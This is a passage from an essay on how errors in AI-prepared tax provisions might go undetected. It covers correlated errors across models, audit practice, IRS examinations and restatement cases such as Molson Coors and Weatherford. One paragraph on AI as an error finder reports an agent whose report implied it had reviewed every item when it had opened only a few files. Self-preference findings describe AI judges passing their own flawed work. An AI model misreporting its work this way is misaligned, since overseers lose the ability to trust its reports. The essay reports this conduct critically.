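Some work comes close to testing how auditors react to a client's use of AI. The Australian standard setter's webpage, *Impact of AI on Auditors* (AUASB, 2025), treats a client's use of AI separately from the auditor's, but it offers considerations for auditors and does not test their behavior. In *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a master's-length thesis, Hadaoui (2026) addresses this situation and argues that existing professional standards do not fully cover its difficulties. The Wisconsin experiment varied whether the client used AI, but it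 tested how managers reacted to an auditor.

Existing experiments suggest that auditors could either trust or distrust a client's AI-prepared estimate. The estimate may well look like the bank's uniform process, with detailed data and the same steps for every item. Auditors found that process more convincing than the alternative, even though it was just as biased. But they also discounted their own firm's approved AI system, so they might be even more suspicious of a client's. Loyalty to their own firm and news reports of AI inventing sources could strengthen that suspicion.

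In many audits neither reaction will occur, because the auditor won't know AI was involved. The auditor will see a well-written memo with a tax manager's name on it and judge it as a person's work.

A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give auditors a provision with a missing allowance, tell half of them that AI had prepared it, and count how many in each group noticed the omission. The test would still be artificial. Participants in Commerford and Holman's experiment worked alone and typically spent about 23 minutes on the case, while a real estimate may pass through a senior, a manager, a partner and a second partner over several weeks. The extra reviewers might correct one person's bias or share it.

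### Accountants working with generative AI

Field studies avoid some of this artificiality, but the available ones measure speed more than missed errors. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of AI across academic disciplines, describes a study by Emett and colleagues of ChatGPT in a multinational's internal audit department. The department reported efficiency gains of 50–80% in preparation, fieldwork and reporting. Auditors could use the saved time to question more judgments, or their employer could assign them more audits.

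Results also differ by task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which AI raised quality scores by 17% on a document comprehension task but lowered them by 12% on a data task. The participants worked in the public sector and used older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how AI affects accountants' work today. But preparing a tax provision involves both kinds of task, and someone who has seen AI summarize a contract well may trust it too much with a schedule of losses.

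*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) shows how people can treat a finished draft, though its "auditors" were testing AI systems for problems, not examining accounts. When a tool drafted their reports, they submitted 150 of 160 without edits. The median report was 52 words with AI assistance and 16 without. One participant said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." Unedited drafts may be accurate, so the lack of edits doesn't measure error, but the results suggest that longer documentation can come with less thought.

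In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) report more favorable evidence. They used more than 310,000 résumés to identify AI workers at the 36 largest audit firms, and concluded that investing in AI improved audit quality and reduced fees. Because the study covers real audit work on a large scale, it deserves considerable weight against the more negative laboratory results. However, the data predate the spread of generative AI, and because they concern the audit firms' own investment, they cannot show how auditors handle a client's AI.

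### What UK regulators found about measurement

Audit firms could answer some of these questions by comparing the results of audits that used a tool with those that did not. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, looked at how the six largest firms there manage automated tools, including AI. According to its *Thematic Review* (2025), the firms had "no formal monitoring" to quantify how the tools affected audit quality.

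Where the firms monitored tools, they mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically for licensing purposes. One firm reported its usage against targets. High usage is consistent with either good audits or automation bias, so usage figures can't replace evidence on quality. All six firms tested tools before release, but only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in the approval template. Others said they covered limitations in training and guidance.

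The review describes processes as of 2024, when the firms' generative AI was mostly chatbots and other productivity tools. The firms were planning better monitoring, so it may have improved since.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) addresses automation bias by suggesting that a reviewer may need to form an independent view and compare the AI output with it. In one example, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes, but the audit firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes. The guidance also says that monitoring a tool's effect on audit quality may provide valuable information, but this is not a requirement. It covers the audit firm's tools, so it offers little help with a client's AI-prepared provision.

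Investigations may eventually provide real cases. In its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), the FRC says it expects "extensive scrutiny" of the use of AI in financial reporting and auditing over the coming year, and that people under investigation must be ready to explain and justify how they used it. Lack of skepticism was already a recurring theme in its concluded audit investigations. But only half of the relevant cases met the FRC's two-year target in 2025/26, so a case that opens now might not produce public findings until 2028 or later.

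## When the preparer and the checker use similar AI

A company that has AI prepare its tax provision may also want AI to review it, since an automated review costs little and can cover every subsidiary. Its auditor may use AI for the same reasons. How much these reviews help depends on their accuracy and on whether they fail on the same cases as the preparer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which one AI checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. At those rates, 5 out of 1,000 wrong tax judgments would get past both checkers if their mistakes were independent, and 50 would if their mistakes overlapped completely. With complete overlap, adding the weaker checker to the better one would catch no further errors.

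### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

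The overlap was larger still on legal questions, which are closer to tax work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on several areas of law, including tax. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting couldn't identify which one.

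Newer models make fewer mistakes but seem to share a larger proportion of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. That implies that when one of them was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. For a group of five smaller models that were right only 66% of the time, the figure works out at a little under half. A second advanced model therefore caught a smaller share of the first one's mistakes, but both were wrong in only about 5% of cases, compared with about 16% for two of the smaller models.

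Using a checking model from another developer may not help much. Hossain and colleagues measured how closely AI judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Advanced judges from different developers scored 0.42, and three of Google's Gemini models scored 0.40. Gorbett and colleagues found less correlation between model families than within them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted differed little. With one method of reading the models' judgments, it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

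Adding more models still leaves some errors that none of them catches. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as the overlap in errors between pairs of models would predict. The models may have given different wrong answers to the same problem, which would at least have revealed a disagreement. Disagreement is less likely when the error is a missing valuation allowance, because the tempting wrong answer is zero.

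None of these tests used a tax provision, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over. But it would be surprising if tax were an exception, since the models learn from much of the same published guidance.

### Whether a model goes easy on its own work

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. When an output failed a requirement, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it if the judge had written it. Panels of judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

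Some of the apparent favoritism may arise because a model that got a question wrong is also bad at grading other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. With that control, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

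For a tax provision, the reason a checker misses an error matters mainly for choosing a fix. Using a different model would fix a bias toward similar AI's work, but it would fix a gap in tax knowledge only if the new model could apply the rule that the first one missed.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives more support for switching models. Across 37 models, checking helped least when a model reviewed its own answers and most when the reviewer came from a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The test was closer to reviewing a finished memo than the one by Hossain and colleagues, in which judges compared two responses, but it used older and smaller models. A company should probably use a different model for the review if it can, but not treat the result as an independent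 opinion.

### One company using one model twice

Suppose the group with the missing $18 million allowance asks the model that prepared its provision to review it in a fresh session. The model would probably catch an addition error in a schedule, because it can redo the sum. But if it used the group's profits to support the subsidiary's losses because it lacked the local rule, it would still lack that rule in the second session. A fresh session also wouldn't supply the information about the lost customer.

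Another developer's model would have the same gaps if it worked from the same files and instructions. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes a check on AI systems that extracted loan conditions from company filings. In 220 sampled filings, all four models had recorded no numerical threshold. Fresh readings of the full text found a threshold in 16 of those filings, and all 16 misses came from a rule in the software that the four models shared.

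A company could also check for contradictions by giving a model a claim and its opposite separately, as Gorbett and colleagues did. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the company can detect the error without knowing the right answer. This would catch a model that agreed both that the group needs an allowance and that it needs none, as a model that tends to agree with the user might. But a model that consistently misreads the rule would pass, because it would accept the wrong claim and reject the correct one.

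Giving the reviewer different material would help more. A reviewer that received the subsidiary's accounts, its customer list and the local tax law, but not the first model's memo, would have a fair chance of finding the missing $18 million, even if it were the same model.

A person may be an even more independent reviewer. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compared forecasts of how much work software projects would take. In the one dataset that included human estimates, the errors of different statistical models had an average correlation of 0.92, while the correlation between human and model errors was 0.31 to 0.34. A person's independence would shrink if they read the AI system's answer first, because finished drafts tend to influence people's judgment.

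### A client and its auditor using related models

An auditor's independent estimate is valuable because someone outside the company produces it. If the client and the auditor both use AI to choose the assumptions, their estimates may be less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different small models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

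In the impairment example, both AI systems might suggest 3% growth because they learned from the same industry reports. The auditor would then appear to have independent support for recording no write-down, and the audit file would show no disagreement for a partner to investigate. Auditors' tendency to discount their own firm's AI would not help, because it affects how they respond to a conflict and there isn't one here.

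The auditor has some protection because audit firms have their own methods and data, and a large firm may have an office in the subsidiary's country. The auditor can also ask which model the client used, although a client that bought a finished tax product may not know. No published study seems to have measured how often clients and auditors use the same models, so it is hard to judge how common this problem is.

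### Many companies using one product

If a popular tax product misreads a rule, the same error could enter many companies' accounts in the same quarter. Suppose 40 customers each own a trademark like the one in RSM's example, and the product applies the pre-2018 rule to all of them. Each customer's allowance would then be $3,200,000 too high.

With so many companies affected, someone may find the error sooner. If each of the 40 companies has a 5% chance of finding it in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. But this assumes the companies search independently. If they share so many auditors, advisers and AI tools that they amount to only four independent searches, the chance is about 19%.

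The other 39 companies then have to learn of the error. The company that finds it might correct it without any disclosure if the amount is immaterial to its accounts. If it reports the problem, the vendor could warn every customer or just fix the product in the next update. Even an unannounced fix would make 39 allowances fall by $3,200,000, and somebody at each company should ask why. Some companies might wrongly record the drop as a change in estimate.

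An undetected error shared by several companies also makes each one look normal. An auditor who compares one company's allowance with those of similar companies might find that they match and be reassured.

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy a business, show how both effects can operate. Many SPACs had classified their warrants, which give holders the right to buy shares later, as equity. While this was common, comparing one SPAC with another would not have revealed the problem. In April 2021, SEC staff published a statement explaining why many of these warrants should be liabilities. This exposed the problem almost everywhere, and many corrections followed. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts more than 1,000 SPAC-related restatements in 2021 and only 13 in 2025.

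SPAC warrants were probably an easy case, because their terms were public and fairly standard. A misread tax rule is similar, because one expert reading of the law can settle it for everyone. A product that tended to overlook which subsidiary owned a tax loss would be harder to expose. The error would differ in size at each company, and a finance team that found it could reasonably assume it was an isolated mistake.

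When people discover the same fault separately, it can take years to be recognized, as happened with the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. From 1999, Horizon showed cash shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. The Post Office trusted the system over the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, many of whom later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having problems. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court did not rule until December 2019 that bugs in the system could cause such shortfalls.

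Horizon's errors were in records of transactions, not in reviewed judgments in audited accounts. The sub-postmasters noticed the errors quickly because the Post Office demanded the money from them, but they lacked the data and authority to prove the system wrong. A tax manager can overrule the software, and an auditor can demand the evidence behind a figure. But a missing allowance costs neither of them money, so neither has the same reason to protest. The case is therefore good evidence that an organization can defend a system's figures for years after people complain, but weak evidence about how long an error lasts when nobody has noticed it.

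### AI as an error finder

AI could also help find many errors sooner, because it can check far more than people have time for. A human auditor usually tests a sample, but an AI system could read every contract and recompute the tax of every subsidiary. It could also list each deferred tax asset that isn't supported by a forecast of local profits, and that list would include the missing $18 million.

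*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to check every claim. The researchers had AI agents write 1,440 memos and checked 77,272 claims in them against official filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but about four in ten memos contained at least one contradicted claim. A reviewer who checked five random claims in an average memo, which had about 54, would have only about a 9% chance of finding even one contradicted claim.

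Machine learning has also outperformed people on some accounting estimates. *Machine learning improves accounting estimates* found that its models predicted insurers' future claims better than managers did in four of five lines of insurance. *Warranty Provisions* (Becker and Schölzel, 2025) found that machine learning consistently beat human estimates of warranty costs at a large European manufacturer. In both cases the models could learn from many past claims whose cost was already known, but there is no comparable record for valuation allowances.

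AI has had more mixed results in tests where it looks for planted errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used mostly Chinese financial documents with planted errors. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning across a document, and human experts found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 85% of the experts'. That means about 145 false alarms from GPT-4o and 8 from the experts for every 100 planted errors. GPT-4o is an old model, so current systems should do better, but a tax department that receives too many false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

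Many planted errors are also the kind that ordinary software can find. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a rule-based checker caught every broken link between financial statements but only 14% of errors in year-over-year figures. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tests accounting agents on synthetic Brazilian tax filings. It started with 15 kinds of defect, and a conventional program could in principle always find 11 of them. A high score on such a test would be weak evidence that an AI system could find a missing allowance.

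*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that problem with a test built from SEC enforcement cases, in which the original accounts had often looked plausible. Models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families struggled, even though one task included restated figures that the original auditor could not have had. These cases involved deliberate deception, so honest mistakes may be easier to find.

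AI agents also sometimes appear to have read files they never opened. In a planning exercise described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24 of 519 files, but its report implied that it had evaluated all 210 items in the backlog. It missed all three planted problems, two of which were in files it never opened. An auditor could guard against this without any tax knowledge by comparing the system's log of opened files with the full list of contracts.

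## Later events that expose a wrong tax figure

Reviewers, auditors and AI checkers mostly work from the documents that exist when the company prepares its accounts. Later, when the company files a tax return, pays the tax, uses its losses or sells a business, someone gets a new figure to compare with the one in the accounts. How soon that happens depends on the error, and for some errors it may never happen.

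### The tax return

A company's tax return is usually ready about nine months after year-end. In International Tax Review's *Accounting for interim taxes*, April Little of Grant Thornton explains that many companies record their return-to-provision adjustment in the third quarter. If the adjustment is large, the company should find out whether the provision contained an error.

In Little's example, a company bases its provision on a state tax rate that turns out to be significantly wrong when it files that year's return. Accountants would typically call the difference an error. But if the company is only updating an old rate to reflect new state rates and a new split of its income between states, most of the difference is a change in estimate.

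According to RSM's *ASC 740* (2025), companies should record these adjustments when they become known, but unresolved items such as state taxes may justify waiting until the fourth quarter. If a company with a December year-end waits, investors would see the correction in its next annual report, about 14 months after the end of the year it relates to.

The comparison works only if the return preparer judges the item independently. Suppose an AI system wrongly tells ABC that it can deduct a $4 million government fine. At ABC's 25% tax rate, the provision is $1 million too low. A return preparer who assesses the fine afresh will reject the deduction, and ABC will record a $1 million adjustment in the autumn.

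But if the return uses the AI system's classification, ABC deducts the fine there too. The provision and the return agree, so the adjustment is zero even though ABC has underpaid its tax by $1 million. This could easily happen, because a company that pays for an AI system to classify thousands of expenses will want to use the results for both. Oracle's *Working with Regional RTA (Return to Accrual)* describes a product that fills in last year's provision automatically and lets the company enter or load the figures from the return. The product can calculate the difference between the two, but it would not reveal this error because the figures match.

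KPMG (2024) noted that some mistakes come to light only when a taxpayer prepares the next year's return or gets ready for an IRS examination. The next return is due more than 21 months after the original year-end. If the same AI system also prepares that return, the company has little chance of catching the error then.

### Tax payments and the published tax rate

A company normally pays its current tax within a year, which clears the liability from its books. If a balance remains or keeps growing, the company has probably recorded a different amount of tax from what it owed. Checking for such a balance can expose a current tax figure that is wrong in the accounts but right on the return. It can't expose ABC's deduction of the fine in both the accounts and the return, because ABC pays the amount on the wrong return and so the liability still clears. It also misses most errors in deferred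 tax, which involves no payment yet.

People outside the company can look at the rate reconciliation, the table in the annual report that explains why a company's tax rate differs from the standard one. SEC staff do use it. WICPA's *Tax rate reconciliation and income tax provision disclosure* (2019) cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC, which found that 22% of the SEC's 2017 comment letters about income tax originated from this table. (In a comment letter, SEC staff question a company about its filings.)

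The accounting update ASU 2023-09 requires US listed companies to publish more detail about their income taxes. It took effect for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2024, so most companies first applied it in reports published in early 2026. They must reconcile tax at the standard rate with the tax they report, in both dollars and percentages, using set categories. They must list separately any reconciling item that is at least 5% of the tax on pretax income at the standard rate, and show tax paid in each country that accounts for 5% or more of the total. RSM notes that the update has no requirements for quarterly reports.

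For the group with the missing $18 million allowance, the 5% threshold is $2.1 million, so the group would have had to list the allowance separately if it had recorded one. Because it didn't, the new table has no line for the allowance. The extra detail should help investors question unusual items that a company has recorded, but it helps much less with missing ones.

### Waiting for the profits

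The obvious test of a valuation allowance is whether the expected income arrives, and tax law sometimes sets a deadline for it. In an example from Deloitte's *7.3 Items Excluded in Part From the AETR*, a company has a $4,000 tax credit that expires two years after the year in which it arose. Based on its income forecast, the company expects to use $3,000 of the credit and records a $1,000 allowance for the rest. By the time the credit expires, it will be clear whether the company used the amount it expected.

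Errors about tax losses can take much longer to surface. US federal losses from before 2018 could generally be carried forward for 20 years, and newer ones do not expire. If an AI system forecasts without good evidence that a loss-making US company will return to profit in the third year, the company's results can't clearly contradict the forecast until that year. By then, the system may have produced a new forecast that moves the recovery to the fifth year.

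The missing $18 million is even harder to detect. The AI system never forecast the subsidiary's profits, so another bad year there would not contradict anything in the memo. To find the error, someone would have to ask why the group was still carrying the asset.

An allowance that is too large tends to surface later as a gain. If RSM's trademark company used the pre-2018 rule and recorded an extra $3,200,000 of allowance, the excess would show up when the company earned a profit, used the losses and paid less tax than its accounts had implied. People are probably less likely to investigate a gain, so they may not recognize the old allowance as an error.

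### Tax examinations

If the same wrong judgment went into both the provision and the return, an IRS examination is the main outside check. An examiner can read the law and the company's records without accepting the AI system's classification.

The Internal Revenue Code's *Limitations on assessment and collection* generally gives the IRS three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. The IRS has six years if the taxpayer left out income worth more than 25% of the gross income on the return, and no limit if the return was fraudulent. The company and the IRS can also agree in writing to extend the period. ABC's error is a wrongly deducted fine, not missing income, so the three-year limit would apply. If ABC filed its 2025 return on 15 October 2026, the IRS would have until October 2029, about three years and eight months after ABC published its accounts.

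The IRS never examines most corporate returns. The newsletter Big Ideas for Small Business cites IRS data showing that by September 2025 the agency had examined 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015 to 2023. The final share should be somewhat higher, because the most recent of those years were still open to examination. The IRS's *Compliance presence*, in the agency's 2025 data book, lists 2021 as the latest tax year outside the limitations period.

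The IRS audits the largest companies far more often. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) analyzes the 7,495 corporate audits that the IRS closed in fiscal 2025. Of these, 281 involved corporations with at least $20 billion in assets. There are nearly 600 corporate groups of that size, so the IRS closed almost one audit for every two groups. This ratio is not the share of groups examined, because an audit can last several years and one group may have more than one. Another 316 audits involved corporations with $5 billion to $20 billion in assets. A listed company with less than $5 billion in assets is much less likely to face an examination in any given year.

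An examiner's proposal also does not prove that the company made an error. In fiscal 2025, the IRS recommended about $8.6 billion of additional tax for the largest corporations, and the companies had not agreed to about $7.4 billion of it, or 86%. Some of them will win and others will settle. If a company settles for less than the amount in its accounts, its estimate may have been reasonable but too optimistic.

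Examinations may become less frequent. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell 36%, from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. In ICIJ's *IRS criminal referrals against big corporations and ultrawealthy plummeted* (2026), agents in the large-business division said their teams were nearly paralyzed. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that the IRS may drop issues earlier in an audit (*How changes at the IRS will affect tax controversy in 2026*).

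Morgan Lewis, also a law firm, is less convinced that large companies face a lower risk. It notes that the IRS closed more audits of the largest corporations in fiscal 2025 than in either of the previous two years. But many of those audits must have begun before the staff cuts, so the figures may not yet reflect the effect of the cuts. Morgan Lewis also reports a growing backlog, which would lengthen the wait even for companies the IRS examines.

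A small group of companies may get an answer much sooner through the Compliance Assurance Process, in which large businesses work with the IRS before they file. More than 100 taxpayers take part. An examiner in the program could question ABC's fine before it reached the return.

None of this helps with a missing valuation allowance, which does not change the tax a company owes.

### Sales and other reorganizations

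Some deferred taxes have no expected settlement date. Ernst & Young's *Lessons learned from our review of restatements* (2012) gives the examples of trademarks with no fixed life and some goodwill. The difference between such an asset's value in the accounts and its value for tax purposes (its tax basis) reverses only if the company sells the asset or writes it down. If an AI system took the wrong tax basis from an old purchase agreement, the error could last as long as the company keeps the asset. A sale could expose the error, because the company has to calculate its taxable gain and the buyer's advisers may check the figures.

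The table shows which event would probably expose each of four errors. It assumes a December year-end and a return filed in October. Apart from the legal deadlines, the entries are inferences from what each event compares.

| Event | Usual time after year-end | Fine deducted in provision only | Fine deducted in provision and return | Missing valuation allowance | Wrong tax basis for a trademark |
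|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tax rate | 2–3 months, then yearly | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Tax return | 9–14 months | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Tax payments | About a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tax examination | Up to about 4 years, or longer by agreement | Normally found already | Yes, if the IRS examines it | No | Rarely |
| Use or expiry of losses | Years, or never | No | No | Often | No |
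| Sale | No fixed time | No | Rarely | Yes, if the group sells the subsidiary | Usually |

### Molson Coors

The brewer Molson Coors found a large error because it reorganized a business. In October 2016 it bought the 58% of the US joint venture MillerCoors that it did not already own. MillerCoors remained a partnership for tax purposes until 2018, and Molson Coors recorded one deferred tax liability on its investment in the whole partnership. When it dissolved the partnership, it had to replace that figure with separate ones for each of MillerCoors' assets and liabilities, and their total did not match the original figure.

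*Basis of Presentation and Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*, in Molson Coors' 2018 annual report, explains what went wrong. Reconciling the liability on the partnership with the tax differences on the assets inside it would have identified the error, but nobody did this after the purchase. As a result, Molson Coors reported net income of $1,998.9 million for 2016 instead of the correct $1,599.8 million, an overstatement of almost 25%.

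The company disclosed the error in early 2019, about two years after it published the 2016 accounts. In the meantime, Congress cut the corporate tax rate, which forced companies to revalue their deferred taxes at the end of 2017. The revaluation reduced the error but didn't expose it. Correcting the 2017 accounts raised that year's net income by $151.4 million, mostly because of the new tax law, but liabilities were still $247.7 million too low at year-end.

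The error did not affect the cash tax benefits of the purchase, so tax payments could not have revealed it. BloombergQuint's *Molson Coors restates 2016, 2017 results on tax accounting error* reports that management called the impact "not material", which is surprising for a 25% overstatement, even one that involved no cash. The article also reports that management found a material weakness in the company's controls.

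The Molson Coors error was closer to an arithmetic error than a judgment error, since a reconciliation would have caught it. It appeared in two annual reports because nobody did the reconciliation. The error might well have lasted longer if the company had kept the partnership.

### Weatherford

Deliberately false tax figures lasted for years at the oil services company Weatherford, despite several opportunities to find them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Weatherford International PLC* (2016), the vice president of tax and a tax manager discovered that the actual tax rate for 2007 was far above what Weatherford had told investors to expect. They added an unsupported adjustment to close the gap, and did the same in each of the next three years. From 2008, new tax software calculated the provision correctly, but they overrode it.

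The auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about the adjustments. The table combines the SEC's findings on the company with those from *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2016).

| Financial year | False adjustment | Reduction in tax expense | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $439.7m | $153.9m | Accepted a spoken explanation that made no sense |
| 2008 | $303.7m | $106.3m | Attributed the adjustment to a different subsidiary in its own papers on the day Weatherford filed its accounts |
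| 2009 | $290.4m | $101.6m | Relied on an explanation apparently copied from the previous year's file |
| 2010 | $286.6m | $100.3m | Found the problem in February 2011, during the audit |

Ernst & Young gave clean opinions on the first three years. A junior member of the team had questioned the first adjustment in an email to the tax partner: "This deserves a huh?" She raised the issue again the next year but never got a satisfactory answer.

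Because the false entries recorded less tax than Weatherford was actually paying, its books also showed a refund that no tax authority owed it. This balance grew from about $156 million at the end of 2009 to $442 million a year later. The SEC listed checks that the auditor failed to perform in 2009, including reconciling the tax balances, comparing earlier provisions with the filed returns, and analyzing the tax rate in enough detail. The returns, payments and tax rate all provided evidence that the figures were wrong, but nobody had made the comparisons.

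In early 2011, Ernst & Young and Weatherford found several other tax errors, including a $13.4 million spreadsheet mistake involving a Slovak subsidiary. Around 15 February, Weatherford's internal auditors concluded that the company's tax controls had a material weakness. Ernst & Young then expanded its checks to include a reconciliation of the tax balances, which exposed the false refund about five days later.

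The SEC says the conduct went undetected for over four fiscal years. The period was about three years if counted from the publication of the first false annual accounts.

Two more restatements followed, the last in December 2012, 21 months after the company's first restatement. They reduced past net income by another $256 million and $186 million. Weatherford had put its vice president of tax in charge of fixing the controls, and according to the SEC, he postponed reviewing major issues the company already knew about. The later corrections also involved poor records and weak controls, so they may resemble ordinary errors more than the original fraud does.

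Weatherford is an imperfect guide to how long AI errors last. Its tax staff gave the auditor misleading answers and booked the adjustments in different subsidiaries from year to year. An honest tax manager who got the same questions about an AI-prepared figure would be more likely to investigate, so the error should be found sooner. But the fraud produced a false refund that eventually grew too large to explain. A missing valuation allowance leaves no such balance to reconcile, so it could go undetected for longer.

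### How common tax restatements are, and what predicts them

Ernst & Young's 2012 review covered US listed companies audited by the four largest accounting firms. Income tax was the leading cause of restatements in 2011, with 18 of 88 causes (20%). In 2010 it ranked second, behind revenue, with 15 of 126 (12%). Ernst & Young assumed the group had about 3,730 companies, so roughly one in 200 restated its annual accounts for a tax error in 2011. These figures are more than a decade old and include both Big R and little r restatements, but not errors too small to require either.

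Many of the errors came from three areas: judging whether the company would use its deferred tax assets, working out the tax basis of assets, and accounting for transactions between companies in the same group. In the first area, companies had wrongly treated a profit forecast as a tax planning strategy, or had looked only at deferred tax assets net of liabilities.

An unusual tax position seems to be a warning sign. *Tax-Related Restatements and Tax Avoidance Behavior* (Adams, Inger and colleagues, 2024) found that companies were more likely to have a tax-related restatement if they avoided either much more or much less tax than their peers. Weak governance increased the likelihood for both groups. The paper also found evidence that companies avoiding a lot of tax may make their accounts harder to understand to escape detection. Some of the pattern could arise because an error in tax expense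 can itself make a company look unusual.

Evidence is mixed on whether deliberately pushing a tax figure toward a desired result leads to misstatements. *Financial Statement Aggressiveness Related to Tax Accounts and Tax-Related Accounting Misstatements* reports that more aggressive tax accounting was associated with a higher likelihood of tax-related misstatements. But *The Financial Reporting Consequences of Last Chance Earnings Management*, which examined companies that adjust tax expense late in the process to reach an earnings target, found no link between these adjustments and tax-related misstatements or SEC comment letters, although its researchers had expected one. The two studies measured different behavior, so both results may be right. Either result would be difficult to apply to an AI system, which may make an aggressive assumption without anyone at the company wanting it to.

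Finding one tax error often seems to lead people to look for others. Tanyi, Klaus and Burton (2020), in *Tax-Related Accounting Restatements and Tax Contingency Reporting*, found that companies increased their reserves for uncertain tax positions in the year they disclosed a tax misstatement, and that the increase came from positions taken in earlier periods. The companies may have discovered that the old reserves were too low or become more cautious.

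Restatements also draw the attention of the IRS. Fox and Wilson (2022), in *Double trouble*, tracked which public filings the agency obtained. It was more likely to obtain filings that announced a restatement than other filings by the same company, and it obtained them faster. Greater IRS attention was associated with higher tax settlements later and with a greater likelihood that the company would mention a tax audit. Adams and colleagues also found more IRS monitoring after tax-related restatements. This attention helps only after somebody has found the first error, but it could help uncover others if a company's AI system has made the same kind of mistake on several returns.

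No published study seems to have measured the duration of tax errors separately from that of other accounting errors. Molson Coors' error lasted about two years and Weatherford's about three, but two large, well-known cases can't establish an average. Both errors left a mismatch that a reconciliation could find, so a pure judgment error, which leaves no such mismatch, could plausibly last longer.

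## How long past misstatements lasted before correction

The false tax figures at Molson Coors and Weatherford lasted longer than most misstatements in the published record. Across all areas of accounting, the average restatement corrects between one and two years of accounts. That average includes both mistakes in a single quarterly report and mistakes that got through several annual audits, but it excludes errors that were never found.

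### Restatement counts and average length

Ideagen, whose Audit Analytics database is behind much of the research on restatements, counted 391 restatements by SEC-registered companies in 2025, down from 477 in 2024. Only 2020 had a lower count in the 20 years of data. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, described this as part of a long-term decline. The count rose in 2024, from 430 in 2023, but the 2025 figure is far below the 1,784 restatements the Center for Audit Quality counted for 2006. Part of the decline is unrelated to accuracy, because fewer companies now file with the SEC, as Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* points out.

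Debt and equity errors appeared in 27% of the 2025 restatements, and revenue errors in 14%. Both areas often depend on how someone reads a contract, so companies and auditors find at least some judgment errors.

The most recent average length appears to be 438 days, or 1.2 years. Ideagen reported this figure with its 2023 count and described it as an increase. The table compares it with earlier figures. Those up to 2012 come from a report by Susan Scholz for the Center for Audit Quality. The averages for 2013–2022 come from *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends*, law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the Center's next report. The 46% comes from the Center's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024).

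| Restatements announced in | Average length, all | Average length, Big R | Share affecting only quarterly accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.61 years | – | 30% |
| 2005 | 2.06 years | 2.32 years | 20% |
| 2006 | 2.01 years | 2.41 years | 28% |
| 2008 | 1.41 years | 1.55 years | 36% |
| 2012 | 1.43 years | 1.52 years | 36% |
| 2013–2022 | 1.44 years | 1.60 years | 46% in 2022 |
| 2023 | 1.20 years | – | – |

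Most of the improvement came between 2006 and 2008. The average duration for 2013–2022 was about the same as in 2012. That period includes the low of 1.05 years that the Center for Audit Quality emphasizes, so some other years in it must have been worse than 2012.

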